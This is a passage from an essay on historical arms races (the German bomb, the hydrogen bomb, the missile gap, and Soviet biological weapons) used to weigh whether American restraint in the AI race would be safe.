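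| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | About 1 to 3 years |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | Between 2 months ahead and 5 months behind |

York argues that five months in second place would have mattered little, because a country needs several years to get from a first test to a large arsenal. In *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, Wellerstein (2012) adds that the United States had 3,057 nuclear weapons in 1955 and the Soviet Union had 200. He doubts that even a Soviet monopoly on hydrogen bombs would have made the American arsenal useless as a deterrent.

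The United States may also have helped the Soviets directly by testing first. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argue in a 1990 article, since put online by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), that fallout from Mike could have revealed the essential secret, strong compression of the fusion fuel before it burned. Britain learned the same secret from the debris of the Soviet test in 1955. The Soviets later said that they had bungled their analysis of Mike's fallout, so nobody can be sure how much they learned from it. They still knew after Mike that a far bigger explosion was possible, just as competitors learned from the release of OpenAI's o1 that its approach to reasoning worked.

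The weakest part of York's reconstruction is its date for an American hydrogen bomb. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the workable design in March 1951, during calculations for a test that the government had added in response to the first Soviet bomb. Wellerstein asks whether they would have found it without the crash programme, and whether that programme sped up the work at all. If the idea had come two years later than York assumes, the Soviet Union might, in his worst case, have been the only country with a hydrogen bomb for more than two years.

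York also concedes part of the case against restraint. Both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950, so Truman's decision did not start the Soviet programme. York puts the chance that American restraint would have led to an agreement on the hydrogen bomb at much less than even. The committee seems to have been right that the United States could wait without much risk, but too hopeful that the Soviet Union would follow its example. York still thought the chance of a deal was worth the small risk. In the preface to his book, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), he concludes that American policy made the arms race substantially faster than the country's security required.

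### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles. According to a later American intelligence recollection, *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, the press credited the Soviets with hundreds of operational launchers, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a major issue in his presidential campaign. He blamed the Eisenhower administration for letting the United States fall behind.

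The forecasts below come from Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history that the CIA published. The revised figures come from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an intelligence estimate that the State Department later published.

| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | About 200 |
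| CIA forecast, 1960 | Between the other two |
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | About 50 |
| Air Force, dissenting in September 1961 | About 50 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

Even the lowest forecast was at least twice the revised figure. The Soviets had put their first long-range missile at only one operational site, because it was too unwieldy to deploy widely, and were waiting for a better model. Most of their effort had gone into shorter-range missiles. The September estimate was that they had 250 to 300 launchers for these, most within reach of Western Europe. Bird and Bird conclude that there was a gap in the United States' favour by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

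Nobody had firm evidence for the high forecasts, but Soviet secrecy made them hard to disprove and Khrushchev's boasts encouraged them. The military services also had money at stake, and the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile threat, gave the highest forecast. One photograph could prove that a missile base existed, but analysts had to search almost everywhere to prove that there were few. President Dwight Eisenhower made this harder when he halted spy flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months to avoid provoking Moscow. In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite took more usable pictures than all 24 earlier spy flights together. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where bases were likely. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, had already reported that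 Khrushchev was bluffing.

After Sputnik, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Some of this was a sensible precaution, since the Soviets did deploy better missiles later, but much of the alarm concerned weapons that did not exist. Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missiles also harmed his own side, because it gave Americans a reason to build more missiles than his real force would have justified. Chinese AI companies run a similar risk when they advertise their best benchmark scores. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro showed a much smaller gap with American models than the American government's tests did, and advocates of racing in Washington can cite the smaller gap.

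### Biological weapons

In the other three cases, any harm from restraint can only be imagined, but the United States did give up biological weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, keeping only defensive research. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to retain the ability to retaliate in kind. Nixon's government decided that germs were unreliable weapons, that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that an American programme would teach poorer countries how to make a cheap means of mass killing.

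The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly enlarged its secret programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. They bred bacteria that resisted antibiotics and built factories that could produce anthrax by the ton. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said the programme had also prepared smallpox for delivery by long-range missile.

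Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. But they did not learn the scale of the programme until another senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the violation in 1992.

Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues who ran the programme did not believe Nixon's pledge of restraint and thought the Americans had merely hidden their work better. Chinese commentators show a similar distrust when they describe calls to slow AI as a trick to preserve American dominance.

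The biological weapons programme gave the Soviet Union an option to kill enormous numbers of people in a major war, in a way that the United States could no longer match in kind. No one can say how much that would have been worth if war had come. It is hard to find any benefit in peacetime. A secret weapon cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, and the Soviet Union could not have used this one openly against the United States without risking nuclear retaliation. There is no sign that it won Moscow any concessions. The programme also consumed money and scientists, and it killed Soviet citizens. At least 66 people died in the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which the authorities blamed on tainted meat but which came from a leak at a military laboratory.

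The United States lost little because it had given up a weapon it thought it could do without. The convention itself gave it almost no protection. If biological weapons could have disarmed a nuclear power, 17 years of undetected cheating would have been catastrophic for the side that complied. In Gan's model of an AI agreement, inspectors have at most 12 months to detect cheating.

### How AI differs from these weapons

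| Case | Could the United States see the rival's progress? | Was second place decisive? | Did the weapon endanger its maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Barely, until troops reached the laboratories | Possibly, in wartime | Mainly the people who produced it |
| Hydrogen bomb | It could detect tests, but not designs | Probably not, with a large atomic arsenal in reserve | Yes, through fallout |
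| Long-range missiles | Poorly, until satellites photographed the bases | No | Mainly through launch accidents |
| Biological weapons | Hardly at all for 17 years | No, because nuclear weapons still deterred | Yes, through leaks |

Poor information led governments to both overestimate and underestimate their rivals. American officials greatly overestimated Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb and the size of the Soviet missile force, but the first Soviet atomic test surprised most of them, and they underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. A government therefore can't correct for its ignorance simply by assuming that every threat is exaggerated. AI is harder to observe than missiles but easier to observe than biological weapons. Satellites can find large data centres, and anyone can test a model once a company has released it. But a laboratory can keep its best model to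 itself, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or serving customers.

In the four cases, no rival came to dominate the United States when it finished second, and the United States gained no lasting dominance over the Soviet Union when it finished first. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes being much more powerful than a rival from being able to impose one's will on it without unacceptable losses. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed. If AI brings only that kind of advantage, he argues, a race could end in a tense standoff like the nuclear one, with both countries worse off than before. But the United States could safely show restraint after 1949 because it could always retaliate with nuclear weapons. If Aschenbrenner is right that advanced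 AI could destroy a rival's nuclear forces, that protection would disappear, and the five-month delay that York found reassuring could be long enough for a decisive defeat.

Earlier weapons races offer the least guidance on the danger a weapon poses to its maker. The Bravo test was much more powerful than its designers had expected and caused one of the worst radiological accidents in American testing. In October 1960 a new Soviet missile blew up on its launch pad while engineers hurried to repair it with the fuel still on board, killing dozens of people. These accidents support the claim that haste is dangerous even without an enemy attack. But the harm was limited, because fallout decays and a burnt-out missile does no further damage. The harm from losing control of AI might have no such limit, and none of these governments had to weigh a comparable risk against the fear of coming second.

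### How far four cases can carry a general claim

These cases can disprove sweeping statements, but they cannot establish how often restraint ends badly. The German bomb and the missile gap show that a feared rival is not always racing. The Soviet germ programme shows that a rival may cheat even when the other side has disarmed first, and that cheating does not always benefit the cheater.

Only one of the four cases involved actual restraint, and it concerned a weapon that the United States did not value highly. The conclusion about the hydrogen bomb depends on York's reconstruction. Three of the cases involve the same two rivals under the same nuclear deterrence, so they are not independent. Even four independent trials of restraint that all ended well would be weak evidence that restraint is safe. If restraint led to disaster half the time, there would still be about a 6 percent chance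 of all four ending well.

Choosing different historical cases would support a different conclusion. In the 1930s Britain rearmed slowly while Germany rearmed fast, and many historians think an earlier start would have left Britain safer. Germany's build-up was partly visible, being behind was dangerous, and more fighter aircraft posed little threat to the country that built them. Under those conditions, a government has good reason to hurry.
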